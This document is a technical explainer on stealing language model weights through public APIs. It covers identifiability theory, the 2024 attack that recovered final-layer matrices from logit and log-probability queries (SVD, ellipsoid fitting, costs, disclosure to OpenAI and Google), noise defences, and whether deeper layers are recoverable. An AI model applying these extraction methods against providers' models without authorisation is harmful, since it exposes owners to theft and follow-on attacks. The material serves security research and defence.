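# Extracting a language model's weights below the final layer: is the obstacle missing algorithms or non-identifiability?

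## What it means for a layer to be unrecoverable

Model extraction, or model stealing, is the attempt to reconstruct a machine-learning model from its answers. Companies that run large language models often keep the weights (the numbers that training sets) secret and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer sends text and gets back text, sometimes with scores for the possible next words. Every answer depends on the weights and so carries some information about them. Owners care about extraction because training is expensive and because a copy can be used to attack the original. Someone with a good copy can search it at leisure for inputs that make the original fail, or test whether a given record was in the training data, which Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call reconnaissance in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*.

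In 2024 researchers recovered the last layer of several deployed language models but saw no way to go one layer deeper. Whether anyone could do better depends on what stopped them. An outsider may be unable to recover a layer because the model's outputs do not contain the information, because collecting it takes too many queries, because nobody can do the computation, or because rounding has removed the digits needed.

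### From tokens to logits

Most of today's large language models are transformers, an architecture for which *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector of h numbers for each token in an embedding matrix, and GPT-style models add a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the first hidden state. A hidden state is the list of h numbers that the model holds for one position at a given depth.

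The hidden states then pass through a stack of blocks, each with two sublayers. Before the attention sublayer, the model normalizes each hidden state. The common variant RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Attention then combines information across positions. Three matrices turn each normalized vector into a query, a key and a value. For each position, the model takes the inner products of its query with the keys of all positions up to and including it. The softmax function turns these inner products into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the average of the corresponding values under those weights. Several of these computations, called heads, run in parallel, and an output matrix combines their results into a vector of width h. The model adds this vector to the hidden state from before normalization,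 a step called residual addition.

The feedforward sublayer then processes each position separately. After another normalization, it computes W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ is a fixed non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A second residual addition ends the block. After the last block, the model normalizes once more and multiplies by the final-layer matrix W to produce one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

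Sebastian Raschka's survey *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, updated in April 2026, finds that recent models are structurally similar to GPT-2, which was released in 2019. The changes it lists are refinements: a rotation that encodes position, attention heads that share keys and values, and a gated feedforward layer called SwiGLU.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) write the model as softmax(W·g(p)), where p is the prompt, W is the final-layer matrix and g is everything below it. W was recoverable because the model's width h is far smaller than its vocabulary. In Meta's LLaMA models, h runs from 4,096 to 8,192, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The dispute is about g, which holds most of the parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, W has about 131 million entries, roughly 2 per cent of the total.

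### Weights that no observation can separate

A model with two weights, a and b, that computes f(x) = abx will output 6x whether its weights are (2, 3) or (1, 6). An outsider who could try every x and read every output exactly still could not tell which pair the model uses.

In geometric terms, the observation map takes a model's weights to everything an outsider could observe through a given kind of access. Here it takes the pair (a, b) to the function abx. A fibre is the set of all weight settings that the map sends to the same observations, in this case the curve of all pairs with ab = 6. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value everywhere on a fibre. The product ab is identifiable, but the weight a is not, and neither is its sign, because (−2, −3) is also on the curve. Collapsing every fibre to a single point gives the identifiable quotient, which is the most that any extraction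 could recover. For this model the quotient is a line, so it has one dimension, while the weight space has two. Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues (2025), in *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning*, recommend this kind of dimension as a more precise measure of a network's expressive power than its parameter count.

A symmetry is a change of weights that leaves the function's output the same on every input. For example, the function abx doesn't change if we divide a by some non-zero c and multiply b by c. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that any two-layer linear network W₂W₁x has the same kind of symmetry. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged, because M⁻¹ and M cancel.

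Symmetries account for much of a fibre, but not always all of it. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give the zero function, yet no choice of c carries one to the other. In this small model, the pairs with ab = 0 form two lines in the plane, which have no area, so the statement "rescaling explains the whole fibre" is generic, meaning that it holds for all weight settings except a set of measure zero. Exceptions in larger networks can have positive volume, and a claim about generic weights cannot exclude those. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) concludes that most architectures have identifiable weight settings, but it also constructs such an exception, a family of settings in which two neurons are active on every input. These neurons behave linearly, so the outsider can mix them as in W₂W₁x, and the fibre gains two free directions beyond the usual reordering and rescaling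 of neurons.

Identifiability is defined relative to the outsider's access. If the outsider may feed f only the input x = 0, every pair of weights gives the same observation, so not even the product is identifiable. Narrower access can merge fibres but never split them. Any claim that a layer is not identifiable must therefore specify which inputs the outsider may choose and which outputs they see.

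### Weights, effective parameters, function

Definitions of recovery also vary. The most ambitious target is the raw weights, exactly as the owner stores them. Jagielski and colleagues call this target a strawman because it is impossible to reach for ReLU networks. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged, and so does reordering the neurons.

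A more sensible target is the effective parameters, the combinations of weights that the known symmetries leave unchanged. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, write them out for attention. A head's query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, and its value matrix only through its product with the head's share of the output matrix. The normalization gains fold into the neighbouring matrices. Using effective parameters reduces the number of unknowns only slightly. In a model of width 4,096 with heads of width 128, one head's query and key matrices hold 1,048,576 numbers, and the symmetry between them removes 16,384 degrees of freedom, about 1.6 per cent.

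Two models are functionally equivalent if they agree on every permitted input, whatever their weights. Jagielski and colleagues regard functional equivalence as the hardest goal that makes sense for someone who sees only inputs and outputs, and they also define weaker goals, such as agreement on most inputs of a given kind. Effective parameters determine the function, but the reverse can fail because weights that compute the same function can differ by more than the known symmetries. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* that distinct parameter settings of multi-head attention can give exactly the same input-output map.

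All the weight settings in a fibre produce the same observations, so an outsider could never distinguish any of them from the original. Non-identifiability can therefore make the original weights permanently impossible to recover, but it cannot by itself prevent someone from building a model that matches every answer the interface could give.

### Four obstacles

When the weights are not identifiable, no algorithm can single them out, however many queries it makes and however long it runs. Different access to the model, or outside knowledge about its weights, can help. Carlini and colleagues give an example of such knowledge. Providers often store weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, and of the infinitely many matrices that would explain the same outputs, only one should contain only values that this rounding allows. Finding that matrix is NP-hard in general, which means that no one knows a method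 that is fast on every instance, so knowing about the rounding would make the weights identifiable but could still leave them hard to compute.

Sometimes the answers determine the weights, but only after an impractically large number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct small ReLU networks that output zero everywhere except inside one box. If k of the input coordinates matter and each can take p values, there are pᵏ possible boxes, and an answer of zero rules out at most one of them. With 8-bit inputs and k = 4, there are more than four billion boxes. This lower bound applies to every algorithm, known or not, but researchers could still show that the networks people actually train are not of this kind. Where nobody has proved a lower bound, a huge query count may only reflect the limits of known methods.

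An outsider may have enough of the model's answers to determine the weights and still be unable to compute them. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, even when both sets of weights are known. Their proof compares a network that always outputs zero with one that outputs something else only if some of a given list of numbers add up to a given target. Deciding whether such numbers exist is a classic hard problem. Better algorithms could help most with this obstacle, because a theorem about the worst case doesn't rule out fast solutions for the many easier cases.

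Finally, real models return rounded numbers. Zheng and colleagues point out that computing offline with more digits cannot restore information missing from the returned values. Better-chosen queries sometimes can. Suppose f(x) = abx returns its output rounded to two decimals, and the product ab is either 6.001 or 6.002. At x = 1, both give 6.00. At x = 1,000, they give 6,001.00 and 6,002.00. Even if x may not exceed 1, the input 0.834 separates them, because one output rounds to 5.00 and the other to 5.01. If x = 1 is the only permitted input, though, no query can distinguish the two products, and the precision problem becomes one of non-identifiability.

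### A neuron with secret signs

Whether weights can be recovered can depend heavily on the outsider's access, as an example with a single neuron shows. Let s be a secret list of n signs, each +1 or −1, and let the neuron compute ReLU(s·x − n + 1), where s·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose the outsider can choose only inputs x whose entries are all +1 or −1.

If x equals s, every product is 1, the sum is n, and the output is 1. If x differs from s in even one place, the sum is at most n − 2, the expression inside the ReLU is at most −1, and the output is 0. Different secrets give different functions, so the secret is identifiable, but each output of 0 rules out only one candidate. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) analysed this search as one for a hidden binary string. If an opponent answers 0 for as long as at least two candidates remain, every answer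 is consistent with some secret, so any correct method needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case, or 1,048,575 for n = 20.

If the outsider can feed in any real numbers, 20 queries reveal all the signs, one per query. To find the first sign, the outsider puts n in the first place and zeros elsewhere. The neuron then computes ReLU(n·s₁ − n + 1), which is 1 if the sign is plus and 0 if it is minus. With exact arithmetic, two queries are enough. If the input is (20, 40, 80, …), doubling each time, a positive output determines all twenty signs. If the output is 0, the same input with its signs reversed gives a positive output that determines them. This shortcut would fail if the model returned 16-bit numbers, because 65,536 possible values cannot distinguish the more than half a million sign patterns that give a positive output.

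Allowing real-valued inputs does not help if every entry must lie between −1 and 1. A non-zero output then requires s·x to exceed n − 1, which can happen only if every product sᵢxᵢ is positive, so the outsider must still guess all the signs at once. If inputs are again limited to lists of +1s and −1s, and the interface also rejects the two lists s and t, then neurons with secrets s and t both output 0 on every permitted input, and the secret is no longer identifiable.

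A sublayer inside a transformer is in a similar position. Its reachable set consists of the vectors that the layers beneath it produce from permitted inputs. Zheng and colleagues note that no query can separate a ReLU neuron from the rest if it never switches on or off within that set. Bhattamishra and colleagues call a class of models efficiently learnable if both the number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially with the model's size. Even a class as simple as Angluin's hidden strings fails this test, but a single attention head of width d passes it with a number of queries proportional to d², provided that the outsider can feed it arbitrary vectors.

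### The dispute

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they saw "no obvious methodology" for extending their attack beyond a single layer, because the models are non-linear, and they invited others to try. They said older extraction methods fail on language models because the models accept tokens rather than real numbers, use activations other than ReLU, contain attention, normalization and residual connections, are far larger, and return limited precision. In June 2026 Khilar, an independent researcher, argued from a toy model in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that the barrier after one layer is "not a missing trick but a property of the observation map", and so a question of identifiability rather than algorithms. The paper leaves an impossibility theorem for realistic architectures as an open problem. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) had earlier proved an identifiability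 result for next-token prediction, but only for the last layer, and called the extension to intermediate layers an open and harder problem.

The two diagnoses differ most clearly on non-linearity. In a purely linear stack, many different sets of weights compute the same function, because any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between two layers without changing the output. With a ReLU between the layers, the weights of a two-layer network are generally determined up to reordering and rescaling its neurons, according to results that Zhao and colleagues collect. Non-linearity therefore often makes the weights more identifiable, even though it makes the equations harder to solve. If non-linearity stopped the 2024 attack, a better method might succeed. But if Khilar is right about realistic models, no method will recover the raw weights through the same interface, and it would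 remain an open question how much of the effective parameters, or of the function, an outsider could obtain.

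## Recovering the final layer of deployed models

Carlini and colleagues recovered the final-layer matrix W of two deployed models up to a change of basis. Their method needs no knowledge of the layers below W. They also proved that nobody could recover W exactly through the same interface.

### The subspace that holds every response

Suppose an outsider can see the full logit vector z = W·g(p) for any prompt p, where g(p) is the final hidden state and W is the final layer's weight matrix. W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each of the hidden state's h entries. Each logit vector is therefore a sum of W's columns, weighted by the entries of the hidden state. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, a logit vector has 32,000 entries, but every logit vector the model can produce lies in the 4,096-dimensional subspace spanned by W's columns.

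Suppose the outsider collects n responses as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden states for the n prompts. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent columns, and the rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor. Q therefore has rank at most h, however many prompts the outsider tries. It has rank exactly h if W has rank h and the hidden states span all h dimensions. In that case, the outsider can find the model's width without knowing any hidden states, by collecting responses until the rank stops rising.

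Rounding errors complicate this by making every new response look slightly independent of the old ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore use the singular value decomposition, which factors Q as UΣVᵀ. U and V have perpendicular columns of length one, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers, called singular values, in decreasing order. Each singular value measures how strongly the responses vary along one direction. In exact arithmetic, only h of them would be non-zero. Rounding makes the rest small but non-zero, so the values drop sharply after the first h, and Carlini and colleagues locate this drop by finding the largest ratio between neighbouring values.

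The same factorization gives W up to a change of basis. Once the outsider discards the tiny singular values, QV = UΣ. Since Q = WH, it follows that UΣ = WG, where G = HV is an invertible h × h matrix. The outsider can compute UΣ but does not know G.

A model with h = 2 and a three-token vocabulary shows what this leaves open. Let W have rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and take three prompts.

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Logits (observed) |
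|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.8, 1.4) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.6, 0.6, 1.4) |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6) | (1.6, −0.6, 0.2) |

All three responses lie in the plane z₃ = z₁/2 + z₂, and the third is a combination of the first two, so the width is 2. The outsider could use the first two responses as the columns of a candidate for W, which would then have rows (1.2, 1.6), (0.8, 0.6) and (1.4, 1.4). With hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−24/7, 25/7), this candidate would reproduce the logits exactly. Any other pair of independent columns in the same plane would also reproduce them exactly, with different hidden states.

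### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

Normalization rules out most of these candidates. Just before applying W, the model rescales every hidden state to the same length. We can take this length to be 1, because the learned gains and the constant that sets the length can be folded into W. The secret hidden states in the table all have length 1. The candidate's hidden states have lengths 1, 1 and about 4.95, so the candidate cannot be the owner's matrix.

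In general, the hidden states lie on a sphere, and a linear map turns a sphere into an ellipsoid. This means there is a symmetric matrix A such that xᵀAx = 1 for every response x, expressed in coordinates of the h-dimensional subspace. The equation is linear in the entries of A, so enough responses determine A through a system of linear equations.

In the small model, the outsider can use z₁ and z₂ as coordinates and look for a, b and c such that az₁² + bz₁z₂ + cz₂² = 1. The three responses give a = 1/4, b = 0 and c = 1. Halving z₁ turns this ellipse into the unit circle, which suggests the hidden state (z₁/2, z₂) and a matrix with rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). This matrix is the owner's W, but the outsider cannot know that. A quarter turn of the circle takes each hidden state (g₁, g₂) to (−g₂, g₁), and the matrix with rows (0, 2), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1) then gives the same logits for all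 three prompts.

For any width, the outsider factors A as MᵀM and obtains W = UM⁻¹O, where U is the basis of the subspace and O is an unknown orthogonal matrix. Orthogonal matrices preserve all lengths and angles. They are rotations, possibly combined with a reflection, and "rotation" here covers both. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, W has 131 million degrees of freedom. An unknown invertible matrix leaves 16.8 million of them undetermined, while an unknown rotation leaves 8.4 million, or 6.4 per cent.

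Halving the ambiguity in this way takes a lot of money and computation. If the normalization also adds a learned offset, the ellipsoid's centre is unknown too, and there are h(h + 3)/2 coefficients to find, about 8.4 million for h = 4,096. Carlini and colleagues fitted the ellipsoid for Pythia-14M, a small open model, but the running time grows as h⁶, and they considered the method prohibitive for large production models. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) accurately fitted the ellipsoid of a model of width 64 and estimated what larger models would require. At OpenAI's September 2025 rates, the responses alone would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, which has width 1,536, and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Extrapolating from runs in at most 256 dimensions, they estimated that the computation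 for a model of that size would take thousands of years, but warned that this was only a rough guide.

At least about h²/2 responses are needed, because with fewer, many ellipsoids pass through all the points collected. Finlayson and colleagues could not prove a comparable bound on the computation, and they left open whether a faster method exists. Getting from "up to an invertible matrix" to "up to a rotation" therefore depends on queries and computing time, and better algorithms might make it easier, though recovering the rotation itself is a separate problem.

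### Why no one can remove the rotation

Carlini and colleagues prove that the final-layer matrix W cannot be recovered exactly (Lemma 4.2). They construct a second model that has a different final-layer matrix but gives the same output on every prompt.

Choose any rotation R. Assume for now that the model uses RMSNorm and that its gains have been folded into the neighbouring matrices. Change the weights as follows:

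- Multiply every token embedding, and every position vector if there are any, by R.
- In each sublayer, replace every matrix M that reads from the normalized hidden state with MRᵀ. These are the query, key and value matrices and the first feedforward matrix.
- Replace every matrix N that writes back to the hidden state with RN, and multiply its bias by R.
- Replace W with WRᵀ.

The new model produces the same logits as the original for any prompt p. Where the original starts with a hidden state x, the new model starts with Rx. Rotation does not change a vector's length, so normalizing Rx gives R times the normalized x. The reading matrices then undo the rotation, because RᵀR is the identity. The queries, keys, values and neuron inputs are therefore unchanged, and so is everything the softmax or activation function computes from them. If the original sublayer adds a vector y to x, the new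 one adds Ry to Rx, which gives R(x + y). The same reasoning applies to every later sublayer, so the final hidden state is Rg(p), and the logits are WRᵀRg(p) = Wg(p).

The two models produce the same output for every prompt, so no number of queries or amount of computing can distinguish them. Yet WRᵀ differs from W unless R is the identity, because W has rank h. The small constant that real normalization layers add to avoid division by zero doesn't change this, since the divisor still depends only on the vector's length.

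Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved the same invariance in *SliceGPT* and used it to shrink models. They rotate a model's hidden states so that most of the variation falls along a few coordinates, then delete the rows and columns that matter least.

The ellipsoid argument recovers W up to a rotation, and the lemma shows that the logits can't determine it any further. The identifiable part of W (with the gains folded in) is therefore WWᵀ, which holds the inner products between the rows for different tokens. In the small example, the rows for tokens 1 and 3 have inner product 2 in both matrices. Khilar tested the recovery numerically on a toy model of width 64. After alignment by a rotation that was far from the identity, the recovered matrix differed from the true one by 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, the limit of the computer's arithmetic.

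The type of normalization determines which changes of basis the proof may use. Without normalization, R could be any invertible matrix, with its inverse in place of Rᵀ. RMSNorm restricts R to rotations. LayerNorm, the older variant, subtracts the mean of the entries before rescaling, so R must also map the all-ones vector to itself or its negative. R can still apply any rotation to the remaining h − 1 dimensions, so W still cannot be recovered exactly. Ashkboos and colleagues also show that a LayerNorm model can be rewritten as an RMSNorm model with the same outputs by moving the subtraction into the preceding matrices.

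In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) finds a narrower set of changes by keeping the gains as a separate list of numbers, one per coordinate, and asking which rotations preserve that form. If the gains differ enough, the only ones that do are reorderings of the coordinates with sign flips in RMSNorm models, and reorderings with a single overall sign flip in LayerNorm models. This restriction matters when moving an edit from one model's coordinates to another's, but it does not make W any more identifiable, because Carlini and colleagues leave the gains untouched and put the whole correction into the matrix that follows them, which works for any rotation as long as no gain is zero.

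Sweeney also tested the permitted changes on real models from seven architectures. Random relabellings changed the logits by at most 0.000128, which is rounding error. Independent sign flips are not permitted in GPT-2 because of its LayerNorm, and they changed the logits by 105.8.

### The results of 2024

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six open models, whose weights they could check. For five of them, the estimated width was within one dimension of the true value. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but appeared to have 757 because its final hidden states varied in only 757 directions at the precision of the test. At 64-bit precision, all 768 were detectable, about a dozen of them very faintly. After the best-fitting change of basis, the recovered matrices differed from the true ones by a root mean square of between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 6 × 10⁻⁴, compared with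 about 2 × 10⁻² for a randomly initialized matrix.

Commercial interfaces did not return full logit vectors, but some returned log-probabilities for a few top tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Together, these two features were enough to reconstruct the remaining log-probabilities. Log-probabilities fix the logits only up to a constant for each prompt. This leaves a little more of W undetermined, because adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all the logits of a prompt equally without changing the probabilities.

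With OpenAI's permission, they then tested five of its models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, which OpenAI had not published. Extracting all of W, up to an invertible matrix, cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage, with errors of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴. They also found the widths of babbage-002 and two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI confirmed all five widths. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the GPT-3.5 widths. They also did not extract W for the GPT-3.5 models, which they estimated would have cost between $2,000 and $8,000.

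At about the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently made the same subspace argument in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Using nearly 6,000 responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They still guessed that the model's width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted responses can only add dimensions. They were more interested in how customers could use the subspace. It differs between models, even between successive checkpoints of a single training run, so customers can use it to detect when a provider changes its model without saying so.

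Carlini and colleagues say they thought of the attack in 2020 but realized only in October 2023 that it would work on deployed models. They notified the affected companies that December. Google changed its interface after a 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited queries that combined a bias with log-probabilities, which made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) reports that from March OpenAI's bias setting no longer affected which tokens appeared in the returned list. Providers that never offered a bias setting, such as Anthropic, were not vulnerable. These changes reduce what an outsider can observe without affecting the mathematics, and interfaces have changed again since.

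### What noise hides

Carlini and colleagues suggested that providers could also add noise to the logits. In June 2026 Khilar measured the effect on the toy model of width 64 by adding independent noise of standard deviation σ to every logit. The model's logits have a typical size of 1.

| Noise σ | Width found | Ratio at the drop | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 64 | 24,800 | 0.000003 |
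| 0.001 | 64 | 2,490 | 0.000032 |
| 0.01 | 64 | 248 | 0.00030 |
| 0.1 | 64 | 24.6 | 0.0029 |
| 1 | 64 | 2.56 | 0.036 |

The width can still be recovered when the noise is as large as the logits. Noise raises the singular values that should be zero to a level proportional to σ, so the drop after the 64th value shrinks as σ grows, but it remains the largest drop. Any noise in the responses causes some error in W, because it tilts and deforms the fitted ellipsoid. This error grows in proportion to the noise and reaches about 0.036σ at the top of the noise range.

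The toy model probably makes the first result look more robust than it is. The width is robust only if the weakest genuine direction is clearly stronger than the noise, and in GPT-2 Small ordinary rounding hid eleven directions. Rounding the weights is less of a problem. Carlini and colleagues found the same width for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with its weights stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits. A provider can also add noise designed to mislead. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide by appending extra columns to W and feeding them random numbers, which did not materially change the model's predictions.

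### Why the step does not repeat

Once the outsider has W, they can recover the hidden state that produced any logit vector, because W has full rank and many more rows than columns. If they have fitted the ellipsoid, they know g(p) for every prompt up to a single rotation shared by all prompts. With the singular value decomposition alone, they know it up to a single invertible matrix. A natural next step is to treat these hidden states as new responses and attack the layer that produced them.

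That layer is a feedforward sublayer. If x is the hidden state that enters it, the final hidden state is g = norm(x + W₂φ(W₁·norm(x) + b₁) + b₂), where norm is the normalization step. The rank argument relied on the response to a sum of two hidden states being the sum of their responses. The non-linear function φ breaks this relation. For example, ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1, but ReLU(1 + (−1)) = ReLU(0) = 0. Carlini and colleagues named this obstacle when they stopped after one layer.

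Yet a linear sublayer would be no easier to recover. If it only multiplied x by an invertible h × h matrix B, with no normalization afterwards, the logits would be WBx, and B could not be separated from the unknown invertible matrix, as in any linear stack. The method works on W because W maps h dimensions into a much larger space, so the logits lie in an h-dimensional subspace that can be found. There is no such subspace for B, because its outputs fill all h dimensions.

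At the final layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, each new prompt supplies 32,000 observed numbers and introduces 4,096 unknowns, the entries of its hidden state, which leaves a surplus of 27,904 observations. Up to an invertible matrix, W contains about 114 million unknowns, and the surplus covers them after exactly 4,096 prompts. One layer down, each prompt supplies at most 4,095 observed numbers, because normalization has discarded the length of the vector, but introduces 4,096 unknowns, the entries of x. As long as the outsider treats each x as a separate unknown, more prompts only increase the shortfall of observations.

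The vectors x are not really separate unknowns, because the lower layers compute all of them from tokens using one fixed set of weights. But to exploit that, the outsider would have to solve for the lower layers at the same time. Someone who could feed chosen vectors directly into the sublayer would know x and avoid this problem, but a public interface accepts only tokens.

This count rules out directly repeating the 2024 method, but it does not show that the sublayer's weights are unidentifiable. The final hidden states form a curved set of points on a sphere, and the set's shape depends on the non-linear layers that produced it. Khilar's toy model addresses whether different weights could produce exactly the same set.

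## The toy model said to show an identifiability barrier

Khilar's toy model has a single feedforward sublayer beneath the final normalization and the final-layer matrix. It computes g = norm(x + W₂ tanh(W₁x)), where x = Bs. The list s holds k = 8 numbers that represent the prompt's content. B is a 64 × 8 matrix that maps s into a hidden space of width h = 64. W₁ feeds m = 32 neurons, and W₂ maps their outputs back into the hidden space.

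Khilar assumes that the outsider receives complete, noiseless logit vectors and has already recovered the final hidden states up to a rotation. Khilar then asks what the outsider can learn from these about the sublayer.

### Eight dimensions in a space of forty

Every input x lies in the 8-dimensional column space of B, and the neurons can only add combinations of the 32 columns of W₂. Before normalization, the hidden states therefore lie in a space of at most 8 + 32 = 40 dimensions. Normalization changes their lengths but keeps them in that space. Khilar found a linear span of exactly 40 dimensions, so the singular value decomposition gives a width of 40 rather than 64. The ellipsoid fit also succeeds, with all 820 coefficients determined, and neither step gives any sign of a non-linear sublayer underneath.

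The intrinsic dimension of a set is the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying in the set. A circle in a plane has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a point on it can only move along the curve. But its linear span has two dimensions, because no single line contains the circle. In the toy model, tanh similarly bends an 8-dimensional set of inputs into a set whose linear span has 40 dimensions.

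Khilar estimated the intrinsic dimension by counting the directions in which points' near neighbours spread, and got 7 to 8. A control model without the sublayer gave 62, against a span of 64. That is close to the 63 dimensions of a full sphere. An outsider who finds an intrinsic dimension far below the span can infer that there is a non-linear bottleneck below the final layer, and roughly how narrow it is. The 2024 method misses this information.

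### The four fibres

Khilar's Proposition 2 holds that the final hidden states determine the sublayer only through its behaviour on the inputs that B can produce. Even that behaviour is fixed only up to a rotation of the hidden space, a change of coordinates for the inputs, and reorderings and sign flips of the neurons. The proposition lists four things that remain free:

- how W₁ acts on directions perpendicular to every possible input x;
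- the number of neurons, m;
- the matrix B, apart from its column space;
- the distribution of the inputs, apart from which inputs can occur.

The first freedom is by far the largest. Let Δ be any matrix that maps every vector in the column space of B to zero. Then (W₁ + Δ)x = W₁x for every x the model can produce, so the neurons receive the same inputs. The column space has 8 dimensions, which leaves 56 perpendicular directions. Each of the 32 neurons has one free weight per perpendicular direction, so 1,792 of W₁'s 2,048 degrees of freedom (87.5 per cent) have no effect on any output. Khilar added a large Δ, with a root sum of squares of about 42, and the logits changed by about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

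Khilar concludes that W₁ lies "almost entirely inside the fiber" and that this is why the 2024 attack stops after one layer. The examples prove that the four freedoms exist in the toy model. Whether they exist in a real transformer depends on assumptions that differ from fiber to fiber.

### Flat inputs and curved inputs

The first fibre requires the inputs to lie in a linear subspace smaller than the whole hidden space. A low intrinsic dimension is not enough. Consider a neuron that computes tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). If the layers below it produce only inputs of the form (s, 0), w₂ never affects the output, so no outsider can find it. If they produce (s, s²) instead, the inputs still form a one-dimensional curve, but the curve spans the plane. An outsider can then work out w₁ + w₂ from the output at (1, 1) and 2w₁ + 4w₂ from the output at (2, 4), and solve for both weights.

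The same holds in any number of dimensions. If the reachable inputs span r of the h dimensions, they leave m(h − r) degrees of freedom in W₁ undetermined, and none when r = h. The curve (s, s², s³, …, s⁶⁴) has an intrinsic dimension of one, but any 64 of its points with distinct non-zero values of s are linearly independent, so they span all 64 dimensions. A sublayer that received only points from this curve would have no fibre of the first kind.

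The fibre can shrink quickly if sublayers are added to Khilar's model. The existing sublayer receives inputs that span 8 dimensions and returns hidden states that span 40. A second sublayer of the same size would have only 24 unreachable directions, so 37.5 per cent of its first matrix would be free, compared with 87.5 per cent in the first sublayer. With generic weights, the second sublayer's outputs would span all 64 dimensions, because it can add up to 32 dimensions to the 40 it receives. A third sublayer would then have no free directions of this kind, although the intrinsic dimension would never exceed 8. Real feedforward sublayers usually have more neurons than the hidden state has entries, so they can fill the space faster.

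Real models that use LayerNorm have a small fibre of the first kind. As Carlini and colleagues note, LayerNorm's centring step removes one dimension. Once we fold the learned gains and offset into the weights and bias, each neuron's inputs sum to zero, so adding the same number to all its incoming weights has no effect. In GPT-2 Small, this leaves one of the 768 directions in each neuron's incoming weights undetermined. RMSNorm has no centring step, so it doesn't create this freedom.

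The fibre disappears for an outsider who can feed arbitrary vectors into the bottom of the stack. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that a sublayer with normalization before it and a residual connection around it can produce every possible output vector. To reach a target y, we need an input x such that x + f(norm(x)) = y, where f is the sublayer. Normalized vectors have bounded length, so the output of f never exceeds some length C. The map that takes x to y − f(norm(x)) therefore sends the ball of radius |y| + C into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this continuous map leaves some point unchanged, and that point is the x we need. Every sublayer above the first can therefore receive any vector as input.

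*Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) assumes this kind of access when it recovers a block's effective parameters. Because a public interface accepts only tokens, the theorem doesn't settle which vectors reach the block, and we need measurements to find out.

### Hidden states in trained transformers

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed layer-by-layer figures in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. For each measurement, they collected 10 million hidden states, subtracted the mean and computed the singular values. They summarized these values as an effective rank, which is the exponential of the values' entropy after rescaling them to sum to one. The effective rank equals the number of dimensions the data span if all the nonzero singular values are equal, and is lower otherwise. For example, singular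 values of 1 and 0.01 give an effective rank of about 1.06, although the data span two dimensions.

| Model and text | Layer | Width | Effective rank | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixed English | 7 | 4,096 | 3,664 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixed English | 15 | 4,096 | 3,611 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixed English | 23 | 4,096 | 3,634 | 89% |
| GPT-2, mixed English | middle | 768 | 656 | 85% |
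| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | middle | 2,560 | 2,327 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | middle | 4,096 | 3,140 | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, code from GitHub | middle | 4,096 | 2,000 | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | middle | 2,560 | 990 | 39% |

The fibre depends on the span of the hidden states, whose dimension is at least as large as their effective rank. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, 100.0 per cent of the singular values exceeded 1 per cent of the largest, a threshold that matches the resolution of the 16-bit format. The hidden states therefore varied measurably in essentially every direction. Wang and colleagues excluded the beginning-of-text token and a few vectors with extreme lengths, but including them could not make the span smaller.

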